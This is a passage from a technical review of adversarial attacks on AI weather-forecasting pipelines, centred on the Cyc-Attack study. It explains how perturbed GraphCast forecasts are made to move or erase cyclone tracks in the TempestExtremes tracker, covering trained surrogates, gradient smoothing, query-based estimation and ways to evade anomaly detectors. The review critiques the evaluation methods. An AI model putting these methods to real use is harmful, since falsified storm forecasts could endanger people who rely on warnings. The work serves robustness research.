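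Pan and colleagues then tested the model in a driving simulator. They injected errors into two object detectors, one using camera images and one using laser scans, and counted the errors in the next stage, which locates the objects. They chose injection rates to imitate clear weather, snow, rain and fog. In some scenarios they injected errors throughout the 200-second run, and in others they injected them in two 50-second bursts. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and used it to predict the number of location errors in the last 20.

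The model had the lowest prediction error in all seven scenarios, but its advantage over older reliability models that ignore propagation was clear only when errors came in bursts. With continuous injection, the downstream error rate is steady and a simple model predicts it well. In the burst scenarios, more than half of the first 180 seconds had no injected errors, but the last 20 seconds, which the models had to predict, fell inside a burst. A constant rate fitted to the first 180 seconds would therefore be too low for the last 20.

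These results support including upstream errors in a reliability model. Pan and colleagues assumed that the effect of these errors fades exponentially without comparing that shape with others, so the results do not show that the decay is exponential. They assumed some kind of decay because new sensor data keeps replacing the old. That reason does not apply within a single GraphCast forecast, which receives no new observations after the start.

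### A cascade with little propagation

In some cascades, most of the final errors do not originate in the earlier stages. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a chain of language models that processes reviews of scientific papers. The models split each review into separate opinions, classify them by topic and group opinions about the same point. Where reviewers disagree with each other or with the paper's authors, a model decides who was right, guided by the conference's summary of the reviews. Human annotators checked the results for 50 papers.

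For disputes between reviewers and authors, the final decision was wrong for 31.41% of the text, measured by word count, when the upstream classification was correct, and for 47.45% when it was not. Misclassified text made up only 11% of the total and accounted for 15.73% of the words in wrong decisions.

Even 15.73% overstates the effect of propagation, because many of those decisions would have been wrong anyway. If decisions on entries with classification errors had been wrong only as often as decisions on the others, the overall error rate would have been 31.41% instead of 33.17%. Propagation therefore explains only about 5% of the errors. Deng, Ke and colleagues note that some papers are harder to judge, which could cause mistakes at both stages, so the true share may be even lower.

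For disputes between reviewers, the corresponding share was 3.17%, but only two entries had imperfect upstream output, which is too few to support any conclusion about this path. Those two entries contained about 27% of the text, and the published percentages imply that only about 2% of that text was wrong, compared with 24.63% for the other entries. Taken literally, these figures would mean that upstream mistakes improved the decisions.

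Improving the classifier would do little for this cascade, because most of the possible gains are in the last task, which is difficult even with perfect input.

### Errors added by the storm tracker

The rules in TempestExtremes may be a poor way to extract a storm's position from a forecast. Changing the downstream stage while keeping the forecast the same can test this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TC-Next*, trained a neural network to predict the position and wind speed of cyclones in the western Pacific from GraphCast's forecasts. On the 2019 and 2020 seasons, the network's average track error was 15–44% lower than that of TempestExtremes on the same forecasts, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. At 18 hours, it was 43.80 km instead of 52.44 km. Errors in wind speed were three to six times smaller.

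In Wu and colleagues' equation, both systems have the same f, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels the upstream error and leaves downstream error. This includes any regular bias in GraphCast's storm positions that a trained network, unlike a fixed rule, can learn to correct.

The comparison is imperfect because TC-Next also receives satellite images and the storm's recent history. The images seem to matter little, since a version trained without them had a track error only 0.7 km higher at 6 hours and 2.2 km higher at 24 hours. Part of the wind-speed gap arises because the highest wind on a forecast grid is a different quantity from the one-minute wind in storm records. The paper also swaps the standard distances for the tracker's pressure and warm-core tests, which may be a misprint.

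A more important limitation is that TC-Next starts from a known storm and always predicts a position, whereas TempestExtremes must first detect the storm. It did so in only 54–70% of cases, depending on the forecast model. Wang and colleagues compared errors only in those cases, so their result covers position errors but not missed storms, which may be TempestExtremes' larger failure.

Climate researchers have studied that problem by running several trackers on the same data. *Intercomparison of four algorithms for detecting tropical cyclones using ERA5* (Bourdin, Fromang and colleagues, 2022) applied four trackers to 40 years of the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather and compared the results with observed storms. One tracker used the TempestExtremes cyclone settings described earlier. The trackers typically found around 80% of the observed storms, but the number of false alarms varied greatly,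 and some trackers reported more false alarms than real cyclones. Many of the false alarms were storms from higher latitudes. Filtering these out still left false alarm rates of 9% to 36%.

Suppose two trackers each find 80 real storms, but 9% of the first tracker's reports are false and 36% of the second's are. The first then reports 88 storms and the second 125. A climate scientist could mistake this difference for a change in the weather. Bourdin and colleagues found that storm counts and durations were especially sensitive to the choice of tracker, although ERA5's storms were too weak under all four trackers.

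The rules explain much of the disagreement. The TempestExtremes settings require a track to last at least 54 hours, while a French tracker called CNRM accepts one-day tracks. Another tracker, OWZ, identifies candidates by rotating, humid air rather than by pressure. A change in forecast humidity could therefore create or remove a storm in OWZ's output, but it cannot affect detections made with the TempestExtremes cyclone settings.

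Thresholds also affect the results of a single tracker. Zarzycki and Ullrich (2017), in *Assessing sensitivities in algorithmic detection of tropical cyclones in climate data*, used the Morris method, which changes one setting at a time from many starting points, to find which thresholds most influenced results such as the storm count. They tested the tracker on four reconstructions of past weather. They also found that measuring a warm core through a deep layer of air worked better than using the temperature at a single level, which is consistent with the thickness test in TempestExtremes.

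Changing the grid can have an effect similar to changing a threshold. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that TempestExtremes tends to find significantly different numbers of cyclones at different resolutions. For a 1.4° grid, the researchers searched for vorticity (local rotation) settings that reproduced the tracks from the original 0.25° data. The Cyc-Attack experiments kept the standard settings on a one-degree grid, which may be another reason so many of their three-day forecasts contained no track.

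For these reasons, researchers often use the same tracker for every weather model they compare, as *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) does, but the tracker's errors still affect every score.

### Average error and the worst case

Nearly all of these results are averages over a test set, and an average can hide severe failures. If 500 storm forecasts miss by 50 km on average, every forecast may miss by about 50 km, or 495 may miss by 40 km and five by 1,040 km. In the CoCoReviewBench check, the chain decided 67% of a paper's disputes correctly on average, but it got every decision right for 48% of the papers and every decision wrong for 18%.

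The average error limits how often large errors can occur. If the average is 50 km, at most 5% of forecasts can miss by 1,000 km or more, since a larger share would push the average above 50 km. But this limit applies only to forecasts included in the average, and the average in the TC-Next comparison excludes every forecast in which TempestExtremes lost the storm.

The limit also doesn't cover data that someone has altered on purpose. If one possible forecast error in 10,000 deletes a storm, a test with random errors will almost always pass, but an attacker can search for the error that works. The same applies to Pan and colleagues' α, because it describes how often random faults propagate, and an attacker would choose faults that do.

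A more accurate upstream model does not necessarily make the detector's decision harder to change. If the true wind at step 3 of the earlier storm example is 10.1 m/s, even a perfect forecast is only 0.1 m/s from the threshold.

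## How the effect is measured at each stage

One number cannot describe an attack on a cascade, because a large change to a forecast may leave a storm tracker's output unchanged, while a tiny one may delete a storm. A useful test measures the size of the perturbation, the resulting change in the upstream output inside and outside the target area, and whether the final decision changed as the attacker intended. It also records unintended changes in the decision, such as the loss of a second storm along with the first.

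### Size of the perturbation

Deng and colleagues measure the size of the change to the forecast by closeness, which they describe as the sum of the absolute changes. The attack works on standardised values, in which one unit is one standard deviation of the variable, so changes to variables measured in pascals and in metres per second can be added together. But the published closeness for Cyc-Attack on three-day forecasts, 0.0004, must be an average per value, not a sum, because a single full-sized PGD step changes one value by 0.01.

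An average change of 0.0004 standard deviations could mean that every value moved by that amount, which nobody would notice, or that one value in 10,000 moved by four standard deviations, which might leave an odd spot on a weather map. Cyc-Attack's perturbations are closer to the second case because it concentrates its changes near the target. Reporting the largest single change and the share of altered values would distinguish the two cases.

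The size of a perturbation is also easier to interpret when there is a natural error to compare it with. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund et al., 2025) limits the change to each observed variable according to that variable's variance, so that the perturbation resembles measurement noise.

### Change inside and outside the target

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, altered the input of weather models so that the models would forecast chosen values at chosen places. They measured the distance between the resulting forecast and the attacker's desired forecast separately inside and outside the target area. The desired forecast is the same as the original one outside that area. The table gives some of their results for North America in standardised units, with lower numbers being better for the attacker.

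| Method | Temperature: error inside | Error outside | Closeness | Precipitation: error inside | Error outside | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.014 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 |
| PGD | 0.41 | 9.75 | 0.035 | 63.0 | 144.0 | 0.267 |
| Random noise | 2.22 | 287.9 | 0.062 | 69.0 | 5,143.5 | 0.927 |

For temperature, FABLE and PGD hit the target about equally well, but PGD disturbed the rest of the forecast seven times as much. For precipitation, FABLE came no closer to the target than random noise did. The noise disturbed the rest of the forecast far more, but it was also 20 times larger, and the noise method kept the best of several random draws. The error of the unaltered forecast would show how much of the error of 69 was there before any attack.

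The "outside" region can cover most of the planet, so averaging over it hides local changes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, on a score that combines seven variables. GenCast was about 1% better globally but 3–5% better around cyclones for most of the first nine days. However, it underestimated peak winds, which TempestExtremes tests, more than FourCastNet 3 did. For a cascade, the most informative upstream measurements are therefore the ones the downstream stage uses: the highest wind within 2° of the storm, the pressure rise around it and the strength of its warm core, each with its margin.

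### Reading the decision from the real tracker

Cyc-Attack uses a surrogate of the tracker to find its perturbations, so the surrogate's output can't show whether they worked on the tracker itself. PGD changes the forecast until the surrogate's output approaches the target, which shows only that the optimisation succeeded. If the surrogate is inaccurate, its output could approach the target without the storm moving in the tracker's output.

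The surrogate also examines each time step separately, while TempestExtremes requires ten steps with sufficient wind. In the earlier example of a storm deleted by one wind value, a surrogate could mark a cyclone at all 12 steps even though TempestExtremes reports none. Deng and colleagues compute their track scores by running TempestExtremes itself on the altered forecasts.

The report of the result should include the tracker's settings. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* requires a track to last at least 12 hours, while the Cyc-Attack study requires at least 54, so a one-day fragment can count as a storm in the first study but not in the second. Fragments are common enough to affect the result. According to *TROPHY* (2023), which presents a rival tracker, TempestExtremes can break a track into pieces where part of it fails a criterion. One storm may then count as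 two tracks, neither of which covers half of the target.

To measure collateral changes in the tracker's decisions, an evaluator can compare the altered forecast's tracks with those from the unaltered forecast. Comparing them only with recorded storms could count real storms as false alarms, because the record may be incomplete. *ByteStorm* (2025), which tests a learned tracker, found that conditions around its false alarms were consistent with weak disturbances missing from the observational record. The storms that the attacker meant to leave alone should be scored separately from the targeted ones, because an attack that does nothing preserves all of them.

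### The Cyc-Attack data and targets

Deng and colleagues used two datasets. TC1 contains 285 tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2024, with 12-step (72-hour) forecasts that start from each storm's first two recorded time steps. The attacks used only the 149 forecasts that contained a track. TC2 contains the ten major storms, with 38-step (228-hour) forecasts.

A program built the target tracks by choosing a new direction at every step after the first. To choose, it scores eight compass directions:

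score = γ₁ · exp(−cos θ_original) + γ₂ · exp(cos θ_previous)

Here θ_original is the angle between the candidate direction and the original storm's movement in that step, and θ_previous is the angle between the candidate direction and the target's last movement. The first term favours turning away from the original path, the second favours a smooth track, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between them. The program adds the chosen direction to the original movement and moves the target in the resulting direction, by the same distance as the original storm.

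The published formula adds the original movement, at its full length in degrees, to a new direction that always has length 1, so the targets of fast storms turn less. If the new direction is at right angles to the original movement, a storm that moves 1° per step turns by 45° and one that moves 2° turns by 27°. The score used to choose the new direction doesn't account for whether the winds could carry a storm that way.

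The target then replaces the original track in the tracker's output, and any other tracks stay unchanged. A forecast with three tracks gives three attacks, each of which moves one storm.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

To score an attack, Deng and colleagues take the reported track closest to the target and count the locations where the two are within a set radius (1° or 2° in the published definitions, about 110 or 220 km). The target counts as detected if at least half of its locations match. A reported track that doesn't match the target at any location is a false alarm. The detection rate (DR) and false alarm rate (FAR) summarise these outcomes.

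On a one-degree grid, the radius has a large effect on how many points fall within it. At the equator, nine grid points lie less than 2° from a target location, counting the location itself, but no other point lies less than 1° away.

A track that matches the target at some locations but fewer than half counts as neither a detection nor a false alarm. Each target starts where the original track starts, so if an attack fails to move a storm, the original track still matches the target at its first location and does not count as a false alarm. An attack that creates the target track but leaves the original in place counts as a full success, even though the map now shows two storms. For Cyc-Attack on TC1, DR was 0.557 and FAR was 0.054, which leaves 39% of the tracks in neither group. A separate removal rate, the share of original tracks that the tracker no longer reports, would show how many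 remain.

The published rates also suggest that DR may not be a share of target tracks. All the methods attacked the same targets, so such a share would have the same denominator for every method, but the smallest whole numbers that reproduce both rates on TC1 suggest different denominators. The three baselines below are earlier attacks that Deng and colleagues adapted to use the same surrogate. ALA uses the Adam optimiser, AOWF is the method of Imgrund and colleagues, and TAAOWPF is PGD as used against wind-power forecasts.

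| Method | DR | FAR | Counts that fit both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 0.557 | 0.054 | 83 and 8 of 149 |
| ALA | 0.320 | 0.139 | 39 and 17 of 122 |
| AOWF | 0.298 | 0.153 | 39 and 20 of 131 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.104 | 0.599 | 22 and 127 of 212 |

DR therefore appears to be a share of the tracks that TempestExtremes reported after the attack, so an attack that erased most storms and produced a few correct tracks could get a high DR. (Cyc-Attack's denominator, 149, happens to equal the number of forecasts.) Cyc-Attack also leads ALA when the denominator is the number of targets. There were at least 149 targets, and if there were exactly 149, Cyc-Attack hit 56% of them and ALA hit 26%.

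### Why location rates and track rates differ

On TC1, Cyc-Attack reached 30% of the target locations, but its DR was 56%. The location rate compares grid cells, while DR also counts near misses and then scores each track as a yes or no. The effect can be seen in an example with four invented storms, each with 12 target locations.

| Storm | Locations in the exact cell | Locations within the radius | Target detected? |
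|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | yes |
| B | 4 | 6 | yes |
| C | 3 | 5 | no |
| D | 1 | 2 | no |

The attack hits 14 of the 48 exact cells (29%) and detects two of the four targets, a detection rate (DR) of 50%. Storms B and C differ by one location within the radius, but one is detected and the other is not. A small improvement in the attack could therefore raise DR sharply or leave it unchanged.

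The false positive rate, the share of non-target cells that the output wrongly marks, is much less useful because nearly every cell on the map is empty and easy to get right. An output with no storms at all would have a perfect rate of zero. A 180 by 360 grid has 64,800 cells, so a rate of 0.0001 is about 6 cells and a rate of 0.0056 is about 363, while a single track covers at most 12 cells in TC1 and 38 in TC2. A version of Cyc-Attack without distance weighting had a false positive rate of only 0.0056 on TC2, but it hit just 30% of the target locations. For a 38-cell target, that is about 11 cells, so only about 3% of the cells it marked were correct.

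Rounding makes the problem worse. On TC1, every method has a false positive rate of 0.0001 or 0.0002, although their FARs range from 5% to 60%. Precision, the share of marked cells that are correct, would distinguish the methods.

These cell counts also suggest that the location rates are calculated from a single map that combines all time steps. TempestExtremes is unlikely to report 363 cyclones at one time step, but the track rates for the same version are consistent with about 18 tracks per storm, and 18 tracks of 20 points each would cover about 360 cells. If the time steps are combined, a storm that reaches the right place a day late counts as correct.

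### Comparing datasets and averaging storms

Cyc-Attack's DR was 0.75 on TC2 and 0.557 on TC1. The two sets differ in more than forecast length, so the gap does not show that longer forecasts are easier to alter. Deng and colleagues chose major storms for TC2, while many TC1 storms are still weak, and their short forecasts leave little room to fall short of the tracker's wind threshold. The version of GraphCast used in the study was also trained on data from 1979 to 2015, which covers the TC2 storms Nargis (2008), Megi (2010) and Haiyan (2013).

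TC2 is also very small. Cyc-Attack's DR and FAR on it match counts of 9 and 1 out of 12 tracks. The published DR interval is 0.54 to 0.96 for Cyc-Attack and 0.01 to 0.43 for ALA, so Cyc-Attack's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Its FAR interval, 0.083 ± 0.093, extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. An exact 95% interval for 1 track out of 12 is 0.002 to 0.38, and this may still be too narrow because it treats tracks from the same forecast as independent.

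On both datasets, the published DR and FAR pool the counts from all forecasts. Suppose an attack leaves one correct track in one forecast and nine false tracks in another. The pooled FAR is 9/10, or 90%, while the average of the two forecasts' rates is 50%. Pooling gives more weight to forecasts with more tracks, so a few bad cases can dominate the result.

Cyc-Attack's pooled FAR on TC1 is less than half of ALA's, but the counts differ by only nine false tracks. When Deng and colleagues compared the methods storm by storm, the improvement in FAR on TC1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The test statistics imply that this comparison covered only about 80 forecasts, compared with 149 for the location rates, probably because FAR is a share of reported tracks and is undefined for forecasts where the tracker reports none.

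Weather researchers face the same problem when they compare models. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) averages position errors only over the storms and forecast times for which every model gives a track, and describes this as standard practice. This makes the comparison fair but ignores lost storms. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore report the tracker's detection rate for all 125 storms, and score positions for the 106 that enough ensemble members captured. They average the scores within each storm first so that every storm has equal weight. Gomez and colleagues likewise show each model's coverage beside its errors, and express those errors relative to a simple persistence forecast. An attack study could likewise count every target, including those for which the tracker reports nothing.

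### Controls

Comparing a perturbation with random noise of the same size shows whether the perturbation's direction matters. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) found that small random changes to a weather model's input barely affected its forecasts, while an optimised perturbation with no size limit could make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected at 120 hours.

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed noise test, adding noise to every input variable and repeating each noise level 30 times. The storm's forecast track stayed accurate with noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, and kept roughly the right direction even at 50%. But noise with a nonzero average made the forecasts nonsensical within a few steps, so the pattern of the noise matters as well as its size.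 They located the storm by its lowest pressure, without the thresholds that could make TempestExtremes lose it.

This result cannot replace a test of GraphCast. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that the error from initial noise levelled off in SFNO, the type of network behind FourCastNetv2, but at first grew exponentially in GraphCast. For a concentrated perturbation like Cyc-Attack's, a good control would change the same values by the same amounts, with each sign chosen at random. Spreading the same total change over the whole globe would make the noise too weak for a fair comparison.

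Ordinary forecast uncertainty provides another baseline. Chalumeau and colleagues ran the storm tracker TempestExtremes on unaltered ensembles, which are sets of slightly different forecasts of the same weather. On average, it found the observed storm in only 73–79% of the AI models' forecasts. A storm that disappears after an attack might therefore have disappeared after a harmless change too. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the physics-based ensemble split into several clusters of possible positions. Moving a track into one of those clusters would be a smaller achievement than moving it where no ensemble member goes, although a forecaster might find the shift into a cluster harder to notice.

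The attack should also be compared with strong baselines. Cyc-Attack penalises large changes far from the target and the three baselines do not, which partly explains why its perturbations are much smaller. Testing each method at one setting is not enough, because Deng, Galib and colleagues found that raising the perturbation budget brought the existing attacks closer to their targets but increased the size of the perturbation and the damage elsewhere. A fairer comparison would tune every method to get equally close to the targets and then compare detection rates, with the unaltered forecast scored against the same targets as a reference.

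In the Cyc-Attack study, the defender looks for unusual weather data. A detector that catches current perturbations may fail once attackers know how it works, because they can add its score to the loss and search for a perturbation that both achieves the attack's goal and evades detection. To test a defence, the evaluator should therefore repeat the optimisation with it in place and report how much DR falls and how much larger the perturbation has to be.

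## Imitating a black-box detector with a trainable copy

To run PGD on a whole cascade, an attacker or a tester needs the gradient of the final decision with respect to the data. The chain rule computes this gradient by multiplying the gradients of the stages. If the cascade ends in a rule-based tracker, the tracker's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too. Three common solutions are to estimate the gradient by running the tracker many times, to use a smooth approximation of its rules when computing gradients, and to train a differentiable copy of it. Cyc-Attack trains a copy, and much of its design deals with the copy's errors.

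### A missing gradient is not protection

*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that turn each input value into a row of bits, one for each threshold the value can reach. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.34 becomes 1000 and 0.74 becomes 1110. If each value can move by at most 0.05, neither can cross a threshold, so the classifier's answer cannot change. If each can move by up to 0.07, both can cross a threshold, which changes two bits.

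The classifier then divides the bits into groups, and each group either supports a class or does not. If at most q groups can change, the winning class still wins if it leads by more than 2q votes, because each changed group can take one vote from the leader and give one to a rival. If the lead is 2q or less, there is no guarantee. Adding thresholds could make attacks much more successful even when accuracy on normal data hardly changed.

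Researchers have mistaken missing gradients for security before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradients being unusable. Its new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Similarly, if PGD fails against a storm tracker, the reason may only be that PGD had no usable gradient.

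### Estimating the gradient from queries

A query is one run of the black-box stage on chosen data. *Random Logit Scaling* gives a simple way to turn queries into a slope, which in the notation used here is:

gradient estimate = [L(Y + μu) − L(Y)] / μ · u

u is a random direction, μ is the size of the trial step and L is the attacker's loss. The estimate points along u if the loss rises in that direction, and the opposite way if it falls. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes this as a score-based method, because it needs a model that outputs confidence scores. TempestExtremes outputs only tracks. A small trial step usually leaves them unchanged, so the two losses are equal and the estimate is zero. A larger step may change a track, but the estimate then gives little information about the slope nearby.

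Another obstacle is the number of forecast values that TempestExtremes uses, which is about 12.3 million over 38 steps. Testing each value separately takes two queries per value, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) explains, so a single PGD step would need almost 25 million runs of the tracker. Changing all the values at once along q random directions takes only 2q queries, but for a given q, the gradient estimate gets worse as the number of values grows. Even for a smooth function with 12.3 million inputs, an estimate from 100 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003 with the true gradient, where 1 means that they point the same way.

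Deng and colleagues ran a random-direction estimator on the ten major storms in TC2. After about 1.5 hours, it had not clearly converged. Its DR was 0 and its FAR was 1, so no reported track matched a target even at one location.

By comparison, Cyc-Attack took 1.17 hours in total to run 1,000 steps for each of 40 attacks (ten storms with four targets each), after about six hours of tuning and training the surrogate. Post-processing with TempestExtremes added about 0.06 hours, or roughly five seconds per attack. At that speed, 1.5 hours allows about 1,000 runs of the tracker, or 100 per storm, which is far too few for 12 million values.

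However, the estimator may not have queried the tracker, because Deng and colleagues write that all the attack methods used the surrogate. If the estimator queried the surrogate, flat thresholds cannot explain its failure, and the number of values is the more likely cause. In either case, the result covers one estimator with a short time limit and does not rule out better query methods. Some of these need only the model's decisions, and start from data that already produce the desired decision, then move that data back towards the original.

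### Smoothing the rules on the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the system's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes from the output back to the input. Athalye and colleagues' method, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the real function on the forward pass and a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The slopes are slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps, but each step starts from the system's real output. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, their attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

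The simplest case is the straight-through estimator, which treats a step such as rounding as if its output equalled its input, with a slope of 1. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses it to get gradients through the rounding in JPEG compression. The method adds a perturbation to personal photos to stop others from training a deepfake generator on them, and it needs these gradients so that the protection survives compression.

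For a threshold, an S-shaped curve is a better approximation. A wind test at 10 m/s can become:

H(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − 10)/τ))

At a wind of 8 m/s with τ = 1, H is 0.12 and rises by about 0.105 for each extra metre per second, so PGD has a direction to follow. With τ = 0.1, the curve is much closer to the real rule, but its slope at 8 m/s is practically zero. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, provide software that makes such replacements for comparisons, sorting and logical operations. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) uses the same principle for simulators with discrete rules, and writes the replacement for a hard function h as:

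h(x) + [h̃(x) − constant copy of h̃(x)]

The bracket equals zero, so the output is exactly h(x). Differentiation ignores the constant copy, which leaves the slope of the smooth function h̃.

Combining several rules needs more care. Suppose a detector reports a storm only if a wind test f and a warm-core test g both equal 1, so its output is f × g. If each test has its own smooth slope on the backward pass but keeps its hard value, the product rule gives:

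slope = (smooth slope of f) × g + f × (smooth slope of g)

If only the wind test fails, g is 1 and the wind receives a useful slope, but if both tests fail, f and g are 0, so the whole slope is 0. An attempt to create a storm in calm weather would start with both tests failing. Paulus and colleagues avoid the zero slope by smoothing the entire product, which replaces the zeros with smooth values of f and g.

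Longer chains of discrete steps can also make training fail. *Lngram* (2026) describes a language-model component that uses thresholds to set the bits of a table address, then reads the entry there. Training with the plain straight-through estimator did not converge because the estimator did not account for how the bits together determine the entry. Training by comparing the results of alternative choices worked.

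TempestExtremes' rules are public, so someone could write a smooth version of them, including the requirement for ten time steps with enough wind. None of the attacks that Deng and colleagues compare uses such a version. Writing one would take considerable work, because the closed-contour test depends on the weakest of many possible paths, and the smooth version would also have to reproduce how StitchNodes groups candidates. Training a copy avoids this work, but the copy may learn different rules.

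### Learning from a detector's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that a copy can be good enough to attack a model whose structure and training data are unknown. They started with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, labelled them with the target model, and trained a substitute on the labels. They then moved each image slightly in the direction that most changed the substitute's output for its label, labelled the new images with the target, and trained again. This concentrated the queries where the decision was likely to change. Choosing the new images with random noise instead did not work.

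Papernot and colleagues used their own accounts to train classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Adversarial images made with the substitute models fooled the MetaMind classifier 84.24% of the time, the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time. Keeping a detector's thresholds secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker can run the detector as often as they like.

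A copy can give accurate outputs but poor gradients. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained a network to imitate the hardware that converts raw sensor data into a finished photo. The network's photos looked like the hardware's, but attacks based on its gradients often failed. They then used the network to perturb the images they wanted to attack, ran the perturbed images through the hardware, and continued training the network on those images and the hardware's outputs. Attacks using the retrained network made an image classifier choose the attacker's class for 93.5% of the images with one hardware processor and 94.4% with another.

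The gradient of a copy can also be tested directly. *DiffGR00T* (2026), a robotics study, moved a robot's planned actions slightly along the gradient of a learned model and measured the real outcome. Over 87 test cases, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.689, so the study uses the gradient "as a direction" and does not rely on the predicted size of the improvement. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), the attacker trains a small network to imitate a system that identifies people from brain signals, then freezes the network before the attack. The paper measures success on the real system, as Deng and colleagues do with their track scores.

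Weather researchers have trained networks on the output of rule-based detectors for years, for reasons unrelated to attacks. *ExtremeWeather* (2016) used TECA, a rule-based program, to label storms in 39,420 images. *Tropical and Extratropical Cyclone Detection Using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that its network for extratropical cyclones ran three times faster than a comparable rule-based method, and that its networks found storm regions that the rules missed. These extra detections can be useful in a weather detector, but they are errors in a surrogate because the attack has to work on the original rules.

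### The Cyc-Attack surrogate

Deng and colleagues use DeepLabV3+, an image-segmentation network, which labels every pixel in an image. Here each pixel is a grid cell. The network receives the same variables as TempestExtremes at one time step and estimates the probability P that each cell contains a tropical cyclone. A cell counts as a storm if P is at least 0.5. The correct label for a cell is "storm" if TempestExtremes included that cell in a track. Because the network processes one time step at a time, the same copy works for 12-step and 38-step forecasts.

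The test set for this network has 578 storm cells among 41.7 million, or about one in 72,000.

With so few storm cells, ordinary training pushes the network toward reporting no storms. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log P for a storm cell and −log(1 − P) for an empty one. Suppose that early in training the network gives every cell a storm probability of P = 0.01. The loss is 4.61 for one storm cell and only about 0.01 for each empty cell, but 72,000 empty cells add up to 724. The quickest way to reduce the total is to lower P everywhere.

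Focal loss multiplies each term by a factor that shrinks when the network is already nearly right. Deng and colleagues square the remaining error, so the loss for one cell with label Z is:

−[(1 − P)² Z log P + P² (1 − Z) log(1 − P)]

The table shows the effect when P is 0.01 everywhere.

| Loss | One storm cell | 72,000 empty cells together | Storm cell's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 724 | 0.6% |
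| Focal loss | 4.51 | 0.07 | 98% |

With focal loss alone, the storm now dominates and the network makes the opposite error, marking too many empty cells as storm. It found 99% of the storm cells in the test set but also marked 0.67% of the empty cells, scattered over the map, or about 480 false cells for each real one. Deng and colleagues suggest that a single isolated cell has no surroundings from which the network can learn a storm's boundary.

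### Turning single cells into soft discs

Their solution is kernel dilation, which gives the cells around each storm partial labels. A cell at a distance of r cells from the storm receives the label

exp(−r² / 2σ²)

if r is no greater than the dilation radius R, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1 and R = 2, for example, the storm's own cell has a label of 1, its four nearest neighbours 0.61, the diagonal neighbours 0.37 and the cells two steps away 0.14. One storm cell becomes a disc of 13 cells, and a prediction that is one cell off earns partial credit.

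This is why the loss differs from standard focal loss, which requires every label to be 0 or 1. A cell labelled 0.61 contributes to both terms, with a weight of 0.61 on the storm term and 0.39 on the empty term. The squared factors also move the value of P that minimises the loss towards 0.5, to about 0.54 for this cell. P is therefore not a reliable estimate of the label, although the minimising value stays on the same side of 0.5 as the label.

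The first, third and fourth columns below give the published results for five radii. The number of false cells per storm cell is calculated from the rounded false positive rates.

| Dilation radius | Cells in the disc | Storm cells found | Empty cells marked as storm | False cells per storm cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.96% | 0.67% | about 480 |
| 1 | 5 | 58.65% | 0.01% | about 7 |
| 2 | 13 | 81.31% | 0.02% | about 14 |
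| 3 | 29 | 93.08% | 0.07% | about 50 |
| 5 | 81 | 93.94% | 0.14% | about 100 |

A radius of 1 removes nearly all the false cells but loses 41% of the storm cells. Larger radii recover most of the lost storm cells, probably because a slightly misplaced large disc still covers the correct cell. Increasing the radius from 3 to 5 doubles the number of false cells but finds less than one percentage point more of the storm cells.

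Many of the false cells at radii of 1 and above are harmless. The test counts only the original storm cell as correct, so a network that marks its whole training disc of radius 2 produces up to 12 false cells per storm. The measured figure is about 14, and Deng and colleagues note that most of these cells cluster around real storms. At radius 0, the false cells would lead an attacker to expect storms where the tracker reports none.

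Deng and colleagues chose a dilation radius of 2 for training the surrogate. They dilated the attacker's target track by a radius of 1, because a larger target radius produces more zigzag tracks. Without dilation, DR on TC1 fell from 0.557 to 0.280, and the number of correct tracks that fits the published rates fell from 83 to 30.

### When the surrogate thinks the work is done

The attack uses almost the same loss as the surrogate's training, with the dilated target track in place of the tracker's labels. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a storm at a target location before the attack has changed anything, the loss there is already small. The attack then does little to create a storm there, although TempestExtremes still detects none. Similarly, if the surrogate misses the original storm, the attack can leave that storm in place because the loss there is already small.

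These errors are likely near the start of the track, where the surrogate's false cells cluster and the target is still close to the original storm.

The calibration mask corrects for this by marking cells where the attacker's target differs from the tracker's output on the original forecast but already matches the surrogate's output on the same forecast. In marked cells, the attack drops the squared factor and uses ordinary cross-entropy.

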